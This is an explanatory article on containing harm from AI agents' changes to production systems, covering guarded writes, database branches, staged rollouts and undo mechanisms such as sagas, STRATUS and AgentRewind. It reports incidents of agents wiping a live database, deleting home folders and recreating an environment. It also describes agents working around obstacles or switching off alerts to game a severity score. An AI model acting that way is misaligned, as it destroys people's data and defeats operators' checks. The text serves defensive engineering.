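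It also matters whether the agent or the system supplies the version number. When the agent supplied the number from memory, 4.9% of the replayed decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models gave a wrong number that happened to match the changed row. When the system recorded the number itself, no decisions led to unsafe writes. The test used small open models, and those that copied the number faithfully caused few errors or none. Stronger agents may therefore rarely make this mistake, but having the system record the number adds almost no overhead.

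How often agents retried after a correct refusal also depended on the information they received. When they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, they tried again 48.2% of the time. When the message named the failed condition and the current value, they tried again 1.6% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues forced the second program to act at the worst possible moment. With ordinary timing, checking and then immediately writing failed in at most 0.2% of attempts, because the gap between the two was so short. A two-day-old rehearsal leaves a much longer gap, so the operator can't count on nothing changing in between. A guard also can't correct a bad plan. If the condition is "no login for three years", as in the agent's original version, all 4,000 telephone customers still meet it on Wednesday.

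### Merging is a live change

Once a rehearsal succeeds, its result still has to get into production. Git4Data does this with a *three-way merge*, which compares the branch and the live table with their common starting point. If only one side has changed a row, the merge keeps that change. If both sides have changed the same row differently, the merge stops, keeps the live version or takes the branch's version, depending on the operator's setting.

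Suppose the branch deletes customer 812 while a salesperson updates the same customer's telephone number in production. Taking the branch's version would delete the customer despite the update. Keeping the live version is probably right, because a customer whose details someone has just updated may still be active.

The merge can't detect every clash. If customer 812 instead places an order, the branch has changed a row in one table and production has gained a row in another. The two changes don't touch the same row, so a merge could leave an order without a customer. Gou and colleagues list as an unsolved problem that changes to different rows can together break a rule that neither breaks alone. Their merge also requires compatible table structures, which limits its use for migrations.

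Neon has no merge, so the operator has to run the script again on production. The script then selects customers afresh, so it would delete someone who passed the three-year mark on Tuesday even if they weren't on the list the staff reviewed. It is safer to save the reviewed list and delete only customers who are on it and still meet the condition. The operator needs a confirmed backup immediately before the live change, however well the rehearsal went.

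### Personal data in the copy

A branch of the wholesaler's database contains every customer's address, discount and payment record. Isolation stops the agent's changes from reaching production, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading this data and sending it elsewhere. Ang, Huang and their team therefore treat the two problems separately. A rehearsal can increase the exposure, since companies often give more people and programs access to test systems than to production.

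Teams usually replace names and addresses with invented ones before the agent gets the copy. This can remove values the rehearsal needs. If a masking script gives every customer a one-word first name, a migration that mishandles "Mary Ann" will pass. The script should therefore preserve the features that matter to the change, such as the number of words in a name or whether a customer has ever logged in.

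Dropping the branch may not remove the data either. In the BranchBench tests, Dolt kept the full history of deleted branches, whereas Neon freed the space. If a customer asks the wholesaler to erase their record, someone has to check old branches as well as old backups.

### A rehearsal that wiped the live database

On 28 July 2026, a developer's coding agent, Claude Opus 5, reset the live database of a personal website during what should have been a comparison. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent ran "migrate diff", a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database's structure. It entered the production database's address as that of the scratch database, which Prisma's *About the shadow database* calls a shadow database, and Prisma wiped the live data. Madden described this hazard in older versions of the tool.

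Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the reset hit all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 product comparisons, its user accounts and its reviews. Prisma then began rebuilding the tables from an outdated set of migrations, so two newer tables disappeared completely. The agent stopped and told the developer what it had done. Backups restored only part of the data, but the developer used them and copies that survived elsewhere to recover or rebuild most of the content. The site still needed unplanned repairs. These accounts all trace back to the developer's own Reddit post.

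Antipov lists human confirmation among the recommended safeguards, along with separate test databases and read-only access by default. Confirmation might not have helped much, because a command called "diff" sounds as if it only compares things. Prisma warns developers never to run its "migrate dev" command in production, but a rule against that command wouldn't have covered "diff". Read-only access would have stopped the reset regardless of the command's name.

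The same confusion happens with files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. This happened most often when the model tried to point the name of the user's home folder to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. These users had usually given the agent full access and turned off the isolation. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent whose test of a clean-up script deleted 700 GB of the developer's data, including a week's work.

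In all these cases, only a name or an address separated the copy from the original, and the agent could get that wrong. It is safer to run the rehearsal under its own account, with a password that production rejects, on a machine that can't reach production over the network. Before the rehearsal starts, the operator's script can try to connect to production from that machine and continue only if the attempt fails. The network block matters even with separate passwords, because an agent working in staging may come across a key to production, as happened at PocketOS.

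## How does a staged rollout limit the harm of a bad change?

A rehearsal on a copy can't reproduce everything that real users do, so a staged rollout runs the change in production, but at first only for a small share of users or machines. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls this share the *canary* and the part still on the old version the *control*. In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it handles. If everyone gets the release at once, 20% of all requests fail, but if it starts with 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01).

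A staged rollout limits how many people a mistake reaches, but it doesn't undo the mistake for those people. In the formula for expected cost, it lowers *L*, the permanent loss, and usually *c*, the cost of recovering. The chance that recovery works, *r*, still depends on backups and other preparation.

*The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that Guillermo Rauch of the hosting company Vercel said in June 2026 that coding agents triggered more than half of its roughly six million daily deployments, up from under 3% six months earlier. That count includes previews, which agents create in large numbers, so the share for live systems may be lower. paddo also cites data on 22,000 developers in which changes merged without review rose by 31.3%. Mistakes in unreviewed changes have to be found some other way.

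### From 1% to 100%

Suppose an agent has rewritten the program that calculates prices on the wholesaler's website. The website shows 50,000 prices a day, and the operator plans this rollout:

| Share of customers | Prices from the new version per day | Wait before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 1 day |
| 10% | 5,000 | 2 days |
| 50% | 25,000 | 2 days |
| 100% | 50,000 | None |

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, can take "four or five business days" to deploy a typical service, according to Graphite, which sells code review tools.

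The first group should be both forgiving and typical, but these aims conflict. The wholesaler's own staff would forgive a wrong price and report it quickly, but none of them has a negotiated discount, which is where the new program is most likely to go wrong. A random 1% of customers is a better test, but that is only 120 people, so the operator should check that some have discounts. Each customer should stay in the same group throughout. Otherwise someone could see one price from the new version and pay another from the old one.

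When a change applies to machines rather than customers, AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* recommends starting each wave with a single server or container. According to other AWS guidance, the company also avoids changing several *availability zones* (groups of data centres that can fail separately) in the same region at once.

The operator then compares the two versions over the same hours, because a difference between Sunday's errors under the old version and Monday's under the new one could come from the working week rather than the change. The operator also measures each version separately. In Google's example, the error rate is 1% across the whole service, which could be mistaken for an ordinary bad day, but 20% in the canary, the part of the service running the new version.

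The wait between stages has to be long enough for a fault to appear. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so running a change at midnight is a poor test of how it will handle the morning rush. A one-day wait covers the rush and the overnight jobs, but not the monthly invoices. The error counts must cover only the time since the release. If the operator judges a 30-minute canary by the errors of the past hour, an unrelated problem from before the release can make the change look bad.

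A stop rule works best if operators write it before the rollout starts, when nobody has an interest in explaining away a bad result. The wholesaler's rule might return everyone to the old version if the new one fails 0.5 percentage points more often than the control, takes twice as long, or shows any price below cost. Google suggests using perhaps no more than a dozen measures. If the rule stops too many good releases, operators start to ignore it or switch it off.

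The agent that wrote the program shouldn't be able to edit the rule or start the next step itself. When an agent at PocketOS ran into an obstacle, it looked for a way around it, and an agent might do the same with a failed check.

If a result breaks the rule, the deployment system sends the first group's requests back to the old version without waiting for a person. This can take seconds if the old version is still running. A *feature flag*, a setting that turns one part of a program on or off, can be even simpler because the operator can switch off the new feature without rolling back the rest of the release.

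There is little good evidence on how many incidents staged rollouts prevent. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze estimates it can prevent a quarter of its incidents this way, including most of those that affect users directly. Davidovich works at Waze and Chamley at Google, which helped build the release tool that Waze uses, so the estimate isn't independent.

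### How many uses does it take to see a failure?

Let *q* be the share of prices that the new version gets wrong. Each price has a chance of 1 − *q* of being right. If the uses are independent, the chance that *n* prices are all right is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If one price in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of at least one failure is 39% after 500 uses and 95% after 3,000. A day at 1% gives the wholesaler only 500 uses, so it probably won't have seen the fault by then. As a rule of thumb, if a fraction *q* of uses fail, it takes about 3/*q* uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

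By the end of each step in the plan, the new version has calculated 500, 10,500 and 60,500 prices. These are the chances that at least one of them was wrong:

| Share of wrong prices | After the 1% step | After the 10% step | After the 50% step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 65% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 45% |

These figures are optimistic because they count a failure as seen even if nobody reports it. For example, a customer who gets an extra 2% off may not complain.

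Failures often aren't independent. Suppose a fault affects only the 12 of 12,000 customers who have two discounts on the same product. The chance that the first group of 120 includes any of them is about 11%, and waiting another week with the same group doesn't change that. Widening the group to 1,200 raises the chance to about 70%. For this kind of fault, the operator learns more from adding customers than from waiting, though this also exposes more customers to the change.

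### When some errors are normal

A single failure reveals a fault in the new version only if such failures never happen otherwise, and most services have some ordinary errors. Suppose 5 requests in 1,000 fail under the old version, because of lost connections and mistyped product numbers, and 6 in 1,000 fail under the new one. In 3,000 uses, that means about 15 failures from the old version and 18 from the new one. Chance alone typically moves such counts up or down by about four, so 18 failures wouldn't show that the new version is worse. The wholesaler's stop rule wouldn't stop the rollout either, because the failure rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points.

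The difference becomes detectable with more uses, because the extra failures grow in proportion to *n* while the random variation grows only with the square root of *n*. To catch this bad version 95% of the time and stop a good one only 5% of the time, the operator needs about 59,000 uses, almost 20 times as many as before, even if the ordinary error rate is known exactly. The planned rollout reaches that number only at the end of the 50% step, when half the customers have had the faulty version for two days. A fault half as common would take about four times as many uses to detect.

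A better measure can help more than a longer wait. Google describes *traffic teeing*, in which a system sends a copy of each request to the new version and discards that version's answers. The wholesaler could calculate every price with both versions, show customers the old version's price and list the differences. A mistyped product number fails in both versions, so it no longer hides the new version's fault. Customers also never see a wrong price from the new version. As with replayed traffic in a rehearsal, the copied requests must not reach the real payment service.

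### Old code has to read what new code has written

After a rollback, the old program runs on data that the new program may have changed. Suppose the old pricing program stores a 12% discount as 12 and the new one stores it as 0.12. After a rollback, the old program would read 0.12 as 0.12% and charge almost the full price, without any error message. This can also happen before a rollback, because both versions run at once during a staged rollout and share a database.

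AWS has found that changes to the way programs store or exchange data are the most common reason it can't roll back a release. These changes can be hard to spot. In one of its examples, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds, and each closes the connection if it receives nothing in that time. Changing the interval to ten seconds means editing one number, but during the rollout the old servers would start closing their connections to the new ones. An agent could easily make such an edit and have it approved by a reviewer.

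AWS avoids the problem by splitting the change into two releases, called Prepare and Activate. For the wholesaler's discounts they would work like this:

| Version | Reads | Writes | Can safely return to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 12 | |
| Prepare | 12 and 0.12 | 12 | Original |
| Activate | 12 and 0.12 | 0.12 | Prepare only |

After the first release, every machine can read the new format, but none writes it until the second release. If the second release is faulty, the operator rolls back to the first, which can read everything in the database. Each record also needs a label for its format, because 0.5 could mean half a percent in the old format or 50% in the new one. AWS stores a version number with its data for this purpose.

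Each release can be reversed on its own, but once a machine has written 0.12, it is no longer safe to reverse both and return to the original program. AWS therefore usually waits a few days between the two releases, until it is confident that nobody will need the original again. It also checks that every machine has completed the first release, because many deployment tools report success once a minimum number of machines are healthy, and even one machine still running the original program would misread the new discounts. As with the old column in expand and contract, the program must still be able to read the old format until every old record has been converted.

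To test a rollback, AWS installs the new version on about half the machines in a test system, then on the rest, and then restores the old version in the same two steps. Each stage lasts long enough for every background job to run at least once. An earlier test system had only one server for each service, so the old and new versions of a service never ran side by side, and the tests couldn't find faults that occurred only when both were running.

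### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released it at 04:09 UTC and reversed it at 05:27, 78 minutes later.

CrowdStrike already used staged rollouts for its main program, the *sensor*. New versions went to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But this update was a file of detection rules. CrowdStrike treated such files as configuration and sent them out without those stages, so even customers who had chosen to stay a version behind could receive it.

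CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to rules that could refer to 21 input values when the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and crash Windows. CrowdStrike's checking program missed the fault because it was also written for 21 values. Four earlier rules of this type had worked in production, which made the company more confident.

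A staged rollout works best on a fault like this. An affected computer crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a certain common type of notification, so *q* was close to 1 and a handful of machines would probably have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike has since added a canary stage, successively wider groups and a waiting time after each. Customers in the later groups now get new rules later, which is a drawback because the rules exist to detect new attacks quickly. For a fault this obvious, though, even a short first stage would probably have prevented most of the crashes.

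Reversing the update protected computers that came online afterwards, but it didn't repair the ones that had crashed. CrowdStrike couldn't report that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online until 29 July, ten days later.

### Google Cloud

A staged rollout failed to catch the fault that caused Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new check to Service Control, the system that compares customers' requests with their quotas and policies. According to Google's incident report (reproduced on the status page of Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer), the code went out region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. In the detection formula, *n* counts uses of the changed code, not days or regions, so *n* was zero and the rollout had no chance of finding the fault.

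On 12 June, an automated update added a policy with blank fields. Google's new code couldn't handle them and crashed repeatedly. Google had released the code in stages, but not the policy that triggered the crashes. In passages quoted by Willison (2025), Google explains that its systems had copied the policy to every region within seconds.

Google's engineers had prepared a "red button" to turn off the new check. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that they found the cause within 10 minutes, were ready to apply the button after about 25 and finished applying it within 40. Most regions recovered within two hours, according to Google's initial analysis, quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, but one took much longer because its quota database was overloaded.

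Google also acknowledged that it should have put the new check behind a feature flag, which would have let it turn the check on one region at a time. A flag helps only if someone triggers the new code while few regions are using it, so for a change like this, the operator should send the first region a policy that is deliberately hard to process instead of waiting for one to arrive.

Configuration and data therefore need stages as much as code does. A faulty data file, caused by a bug in the program that generated it, also triggered the November 2025 outage at the internet company Cloudflare (2025). According to Graphite, AWS releases configuration changes and feature flags in the same kind of stages as its code. An agent's operator should do the same, even though editing a setting seems like a smaller step than releasing a program.

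Faults can also stay hidden for longer than any reasonable wait. A 20-hour Microsoft outage in November 2026 began with a fix that the company had shipped months earlier, according to *Microsoft's outage started with a fix* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Automation then made the outage worse by moving work away from failed servers and overloading the ones that still worked, as CircleID's *How Microsoft's Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* describes. An automatic rollback that restarts every machine at once could cause similar trouble, so a large operator may need to roll back in steps too.

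### Amazon

Amazon's online shop had a series of outages in March 2026, and accounts of AI's part in them conflict. The outage on 5 March lasted about six hours, and Amazon attributed it to "a software code deployment" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems*, drawing on internal documents, reports that orders in North America fell by 99%, a loss of about 6.3 million orders. The change had reportedly skipped the company's formal approval process. Amazon reportedly lost nearly 120,000 orders in another incident, with its AI coding assistant, Q, as one of the main contributors.

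Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for a meeting about the outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki.

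Both sides describe mistakes that spread too far, though the published evidence doesn't settle how much AI contributed. The briefing note referred to a "high blast radius", meaning that a single change affected many things at once. Amazon conceded in its reply that its systems allowed an engineer's error "to have broader impact than it should have". Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* quotes a report that some updates spread widely because the systems distributing them lacked suitable safeguards, and that other incidents corrupted data that took hours to repair. None of these accounts establishes which changes went through a staged rollout, so it's hard to say how much one would have helped.

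According to NDTV, Amazon responded with a 90-day programme for 335 important systems, in which engineers must document each change and get two reviews. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, which could be consistent with NDTV's report if the rules apply to all engineers. Either way, a second reviewer doesn't limit the harm from a bad change that passes review.

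An earlier incident, in December 2025, was better contained. AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder. Amazon blamed badly configured access rights rather than AI, and said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. If so, the division into regions limited the harm even though nobody had planned the deletion as a staged change. Separate regions with separate access rights can limit the harm from an agent's unexpected changes even when those changes bypass a staged rollout.

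### Where staging falls short

A staged rollout can fail to limit the harm if the old and new versions share a database. The new pricing program could accidentally clear every customer's discount while running on a single machine that serves 1% of the traffic. Comparing it with the control would not reveal the problem, because both versions would then show the same wrong prices. Google therefore recommends fixed limits as well as comparisons. The wholesaler could, for example, set an alarm for when the number of customers with discounts falls by more than 1% in an hour.

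Some database changes can't be rolled out to 1% of users first, because a column in a shared table exists for every user or for none. Changes to rows are easier to divide. The operator can let an agent edit 50 customers' records, check them and then allow the next 500. A larger company can also keep groups of customers in separate databases and change one database at a time, though it then has more databases to maintain.

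Errors that take a long time to notice can pass through every stage. If the new program rounds each invoice down by a penny, nobody may notice until the accountant checks the year's figures, long after the five-day rollout has finished. A longer wait helps a little, but no company will hold every release for a year. It's more practical to record which version of the program wrote each invoice, so that staff can later find the wrong ones.

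Even a rollout that works as planned harms some of the first group. If the new version gets 20% of prices wrong and the operator notices after a day, the 1% step has produced 100 wrong prices instead of the 10,000 a full release would have produced. After the rollback, the staff still have to correct any orders placed at those prices. If they wait until the 50% step to make a backup, it will already contain those errors. They should therefore make the backup and list the customers in the first group before the 1% step, then log everything the new version writes for those customers.

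## Can software undo a series of agent actions without destroying later work?

An agent's mistake often spans several actions, and other people may keep working before anyone notices it. Suppose the wholesaler's agent reorganises the price groups by creating a group called Trade, moving 300 customers into it from a group called Shops, and deleting Shops. Two hours later the operator decides this was wrong, but salespeople have already changed some of these customers' discounts and added two new customers to Trade.

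Let *s* be the state before the agent started, *t* the agent's work and *x* other people's later work. The database now holds *x*(*t*(*s*)). Restoring a snapshot gives *s*, which discards *x* as well as *t*. The operator wants *x*(*s*), the state the database would be in if the agent had done nothing. Software can try to reach it by running actions that reverse the agent's, by merging versions of the data, or by restoring *s* and repeating other people's work.

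### Compensating in reverse order

Garcia-Molina and Salem chose opposite actions for their sagas. Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensating step *C*ᵢ, and the system guarantees one of two outcomes. Either all the steps finish, or the system runs the compensations for the finished steps, starting with the last:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

For the price groups, *C*₃ recreates Shops, then *C*₂ moves the 300 customers back, and finally *C*₁ deletes Trade. *C*₃ has to run before *C*₂ because *C*₂ would fail if Shops didn't exist yet.

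A compensation reverses a step's own change instead of restoring the old value. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a step reserves a seat on a flight, and its compensation subtracts one from the number of reservations. If the flight had 40 reservations, the agent added one, and other customers then added three, subtracting one from 44 leaves 43, the number there would have been without the agent's reservation. Restoring the old value of 40 would erase the other customers' three reservations.

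Subtracting an amount that an agent added by mistake preserves later additions and subtractions, because their order doesn't affect the result. With many other operations, order matters. If an agent wrongly adds 5 loyalty points to a customer's 100 and a promotion then doubles the total to 210, subtracting 5 leaves 205, but the customer should have 200. Whoever writes a compensating action therefore has to consider what other people might do between the original step and its reversal.

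The system also has to record how to undo each step somewhere that survives a crash. In a saga, the system does this by logging, as each step finishes, which compensating program to run and with what inputs. If an agent keeps this information only in its memory, the crash that interrupts the job can also erase it.

Compensations can fail too. If someone has created a new group called Shops in the meantime, *C*₃ may stop with an error, and running it again will produce the same error. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing an alternative compensation or asking a programmer to correct the failed one. The saga holds no locks while it waits, so everyone else can continue working. This avoids an outage, but more later work accumulates before the undo is finished.

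### The undo stack in STRATUS

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a similar mechanism for AI agents that repair cloud services. One agent detects a failure and a second diagnoses it, both with read-only access. A third tries to repair it, and a fourth undoes the repair if it makes things worse.

Most of the repairs go through Kubernetes, a system for running programs on many servers. Its users describe the state they want, such as three running copies of a program, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the servers to match. Many changes are easy to undo because Kubernetes restores the earlier arrangement when users restore the earlier description.

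Before each change, STRATUS saves the affected part's old description on top of a stack. If the agent edits a program's settings twice and then deletes a running copy, the undo agent recreates the copy, reverses the second edit, and then reverses the first. It restores only the parts that the repair touched.

Every action must have an undo, so STRATUS replaces some destructive actions with recoverable ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume when the agent tries to delete it. It blocks destructive actions that it can't convert. Chen and colleagues concede that STRATUS's rules may not recognise every destructive action, so an unusual command could still get through.

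To decide whether to keep a repair, STRATUS calculates a severity score for the system's state *s*:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁·(number of alerts) + *w*₂·(number of broken service commitments) + *w*₃·(number of unhealthy machines)

The weights *w* are positive, and a complete crash scores infinity. A repair can contain up to 20 commands. After the last one, STRATUS keeps the repair if the score is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes all of it.

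From this rule, Chen and colleagues prove that severity never ends up above its level when the failure was detected, which they call *b*. Reading doesn't change the state, a repair that STRATUS keeps ends at or below its starting score, and an undone repair returns to its starting score. If severity was no higher than *b* before an action, it is therefore no higher afterwards. The design relies on three assumptions:

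- Only one agent can change the system at a time.
- The undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- Each repair has a limited number of commands.

The proof itself needs only the first two. The third limits how long a bad repair can continue before the check.

### Did undo help STRATUS solve problems?

Chen and colleagues tested three versions on 13 simulated cloud failures, using GPT-4o as the model:

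| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |
| Retry without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |

Retrying from the state a failed attempt left behind solved only one more problem than a single attempt did, while restarting from the original state solved seven more. This is plausibly because a failed repair adds a second fault, so the next attempt has to deal with both.

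With only 13 problems, each one changes the success rate by almost 8 percentage points. The comparison also exaggerates the advantage over other agents, because the test suite's own GPT-4o agent solved six of the 13 without this undo mechanism. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and a current agent would probably repair more failures on the first attempt and clean up better after a bad one, so undo would add less. The test still supports undoing a failed attempt before retrying, but the size of the gain could be very different today.

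### Harm that the severity score misses

The guarantee covers only what the score counts. If the repair agent deleted 4,000 customer records to free disk space, the deletion might trigger no alerts and leave every machine healthy. The score would then stay the same or fall, so STRATUS would keep the repair. An agent could also lower the score by switching off an alert, unless something else prevented it.

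Since the score is a sum, a reduction in one kind of harm can also offset an increase in another. With equal weights, a repair that clears five alerts but breaks three service commitments lowers severity by two, so STRATUS keeps it, even though the customers affected by those commitments might consider the result worse. An operator who adopts this rule should probably add fixed limits, like those Google recommends for staged rollouts, such as a ban on any drop in the number of customer records.

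Users are also affected by every state before the undo. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent shuts down all copies of a program, installs a faulty version and starts three copies of it. Severity rises from 15 to 24 to 30, and STRATUS then returns it to 15. The other agents see only the 15 before and the 15 after, which are the only states that count as "externally visible" in the proof. A customer who tried to place an order when severity was 30 got an error, and the undo doesn't change that. Even the successful upgrade in the same set of examples raises severity from 15 to 22 before lowering it to 11.

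The proof's assumptions are harder to satisfy in production. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is difficult when programs keep their own data or deal with outside systems. For example, recreating a deleted program from its description doesn't recover orders that it held only in memory. STRATUS lets only one of its own agents write at a time, but this doesn't stop a human engineer or a customer from changing something. A surge of visitors during a good repair could also raise severity and cause STRATUS to undo the repair.

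### Rewinding the agent along with its files

If software restores an agent's files but not its record of the conversation and its own actions, the agent may rely on a file that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves both before each decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it picks an earlier point from a list and writes a short note about what went wrong. The software restores the files and the conversation to that point and adds the note so that the agent doesn't repeat the mistake.

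One of their tasks shows how this differs from starting over. An agent had to repair a program library and list a set of image files, six of them deliberately damaged, without altering any of them. It repaired the library correctly but then ran the listing tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six damaged files. In separate runs:

- An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it finished with nine of the ten requirements met.
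- An agent that restarted got the originals back each time but lost the repaired library too. After 26 restarts it met eight requirements.
- An agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the listing, kept the repair and met all ten.

On 82 engineering tasks, agents using GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% without AgentRewind and 87.8% with it. Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each from the same point, once with AgentRewind and once without it. Fifteen succeeded with AgentRewind, compared with four without it.

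The researchers built this set of tasks themselves, and many of them involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. A checking program also reported which requirement the agent had failed, information that an agent at work often wouldn't have. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another team's set of tasks, the gain was much smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

The most useful result for an operator may be that a partial undo can be worse than none, because the agent acts on incorrect information about its files. With file restoration removed, so that the system restored only the conversation and note, the agent completed only 43.9% of the tasks, fewer than with no rewinding at all.

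The note can mislead in the same way. For example, "the price list is now converted" stops being true once the software restores the old list. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, separate lasting lessons, such as which setting overwrites files, from claims about the current state. A reviewing model also decides whether to go back at all, and aims for the latest point without the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible. Their method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives they tested.

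### Saving the state after every action

AgentRewind doesn't save running programs. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) saves the files together with the memory of the agent's program. Saving is quick because little changes between actions. In the paper's coding runs, an average step altered about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the program's memory.

DeltaBox keeps files in layers. To save a state, it freezes the current layer and adds an empty one on top, which receives all later changes. To go back, it switches to the layers of the saved state. It also keeps a frozen copy of the program and restores memory by starting a new copy from the frozen one. The restored program gets its next command only once the files match the saved state.

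DeltaBox saves a state in about 11 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for its language model anyway, and restores one in about 2 milliseconds. In replays of 12 coding runs that tried many alternative solutions, saving and restoring took 39–51% of the running time on two existing systems and 1–2% on DeltaBox.

That speed matters most for an agent that often returns to earlier states. An operator who only wants protection against mistakes could often use a slower tool. E2B, one of the systems in the comparison, takes about a second to save a state, so saving after each of 50 actions would add less than a minute.

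Neither AgentRewind nor DeltaBox reverses what an agent has done to a remote database. After a rollback, the agent may repeat the change because its restored memory may contain no record of it. Dong and colleagues leave handling such changes to the remote service, which needs its own transactions or compensating actions.

Both systems also work inside a space that belongs to the agent, where there is usually no later work by other people to lose. In a shared file or database, undoing the agent's actions could destroy changes that other people made afterwards.

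### When someone else has edited the file

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. An agent edited a file, sometimes another writer edited it afterwards, and then a program tried to undo the agent's edit in one of three ways. They used four versions of the file, and all four gave the same results:

| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
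|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In another paragraph | **Later work erased** | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | **Later work erased** | Left for a person | Left for a person |

Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight cases that had any. Each of those restorations still passed the usual test, which is whether the file matches its earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend checking after an undo that the mistake is gone and that later legitimate changes are still there.

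The three-way merge works as it does for database branches, with the file just after the agent's edit as the common starting point and the saved original and the current file as the two sides. If the agent changed the second paragraph and a colleague changed the fifth, the merge takes the second from the original and the fifth from the current file. If both changed the same line, the program can't determine what the colleague would have written without the agent's edit, so it stops.

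An agent made a commit in Git, and a contributor then added another. A command to undo the latest commit, meant to reverse the agent's, removed the contributor's from the project's current history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file stayed on disk. An undo command should therefore name the exact change to reverse. Checking first whether the agent's commit was still the latest stopped the undo and preserved the contributor's commit.

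Waghmare and Sufi found the same conflict in SQLite databases. An agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and dropping the table deleted that row. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent started, so comparing it with the original would have revealed no problem.

Reversing a single value went better. The test program wrote the saved value back only if the row had not changed since the agent's update. Later edits to other rows survived, and if someone had edited the same row, the undo changed nothing. For the wholesaler, the command could be "set customer 812's discount back to 12% if it is still 10%". But if a salesperson had meanwhile agreed on 10% with the customer and saved the record again, this command would overwrite the agreed discount. Checking the row's version instead of its value would prevent that.

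These tests were small and artificial, with two examples for each Git or SQLite scenario, so they don't show how often such conflicts happen in practice. The edits also happened one after another, so the tests didn't cover changes made between the program's check and its undo.

### Later work that depends on the mistake

Edits can depend on each other without touching the same line or row. For example, the agent's three actions don't overlap with the new records for the two customers whom the salespeople added to Trade, so a merge might find no conflict. But if the undo deletes Trade, those two customers belong to a group that no longer exists. There is also no obvious *x*(*s*) to aim for, because nobody could have added customers to Trade if the agent had never created it.

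Garcia-Molina and Salem accept this risk. Other users can see and use a saga's partial results before it finishes, and compensating for a step doesn't automatically undo work that relied on it. The system could safely refuse to delete Trade while it has customers, but the undo would then stop at its last step, and someone would have to decide where the two customers belong.

### Rewind, repair and replay

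Brown and Patterson (2003) used the third approach in *Undo for Operators*. Their software first restores everything, including the operating system, to a point before the mistake. The operator then makes repairs, and the software repeats what users did after that point. They built it for an email server, where an administrator might misconfigure a spam filter and notice only after the server has lost several hours of mail.

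The method depends on a small program in front of the server that logs each user's request, such as "delete this message", rather than the server's processing of it. If the faulty filter rejected a message, the repaired server can still deliver it because the log contains the message itself, whereas a log of the results would contain only the rejection. Each message also gets a permanent identifier, because the server's own numbering can change during the repair.

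Repeating requests can change things that users have already seen. The software compares the new results with the old ones. If a message someone has read is now different or missing, it puts an explanation in that person's mailbox. It ignores most other differences, since the repair is meant to correct bad results.

It also handles later actions that depend on the mistake. Suppose a user deleted a message after reading it, and the repair changes its text. The user might have kept the corrected version, so the software cancels the deletion and tells the user. The software also doesn't rerun every request. If the server told a user that a folder name was invalid, the user has probably chosen another name by now, so the software skips the failed request.

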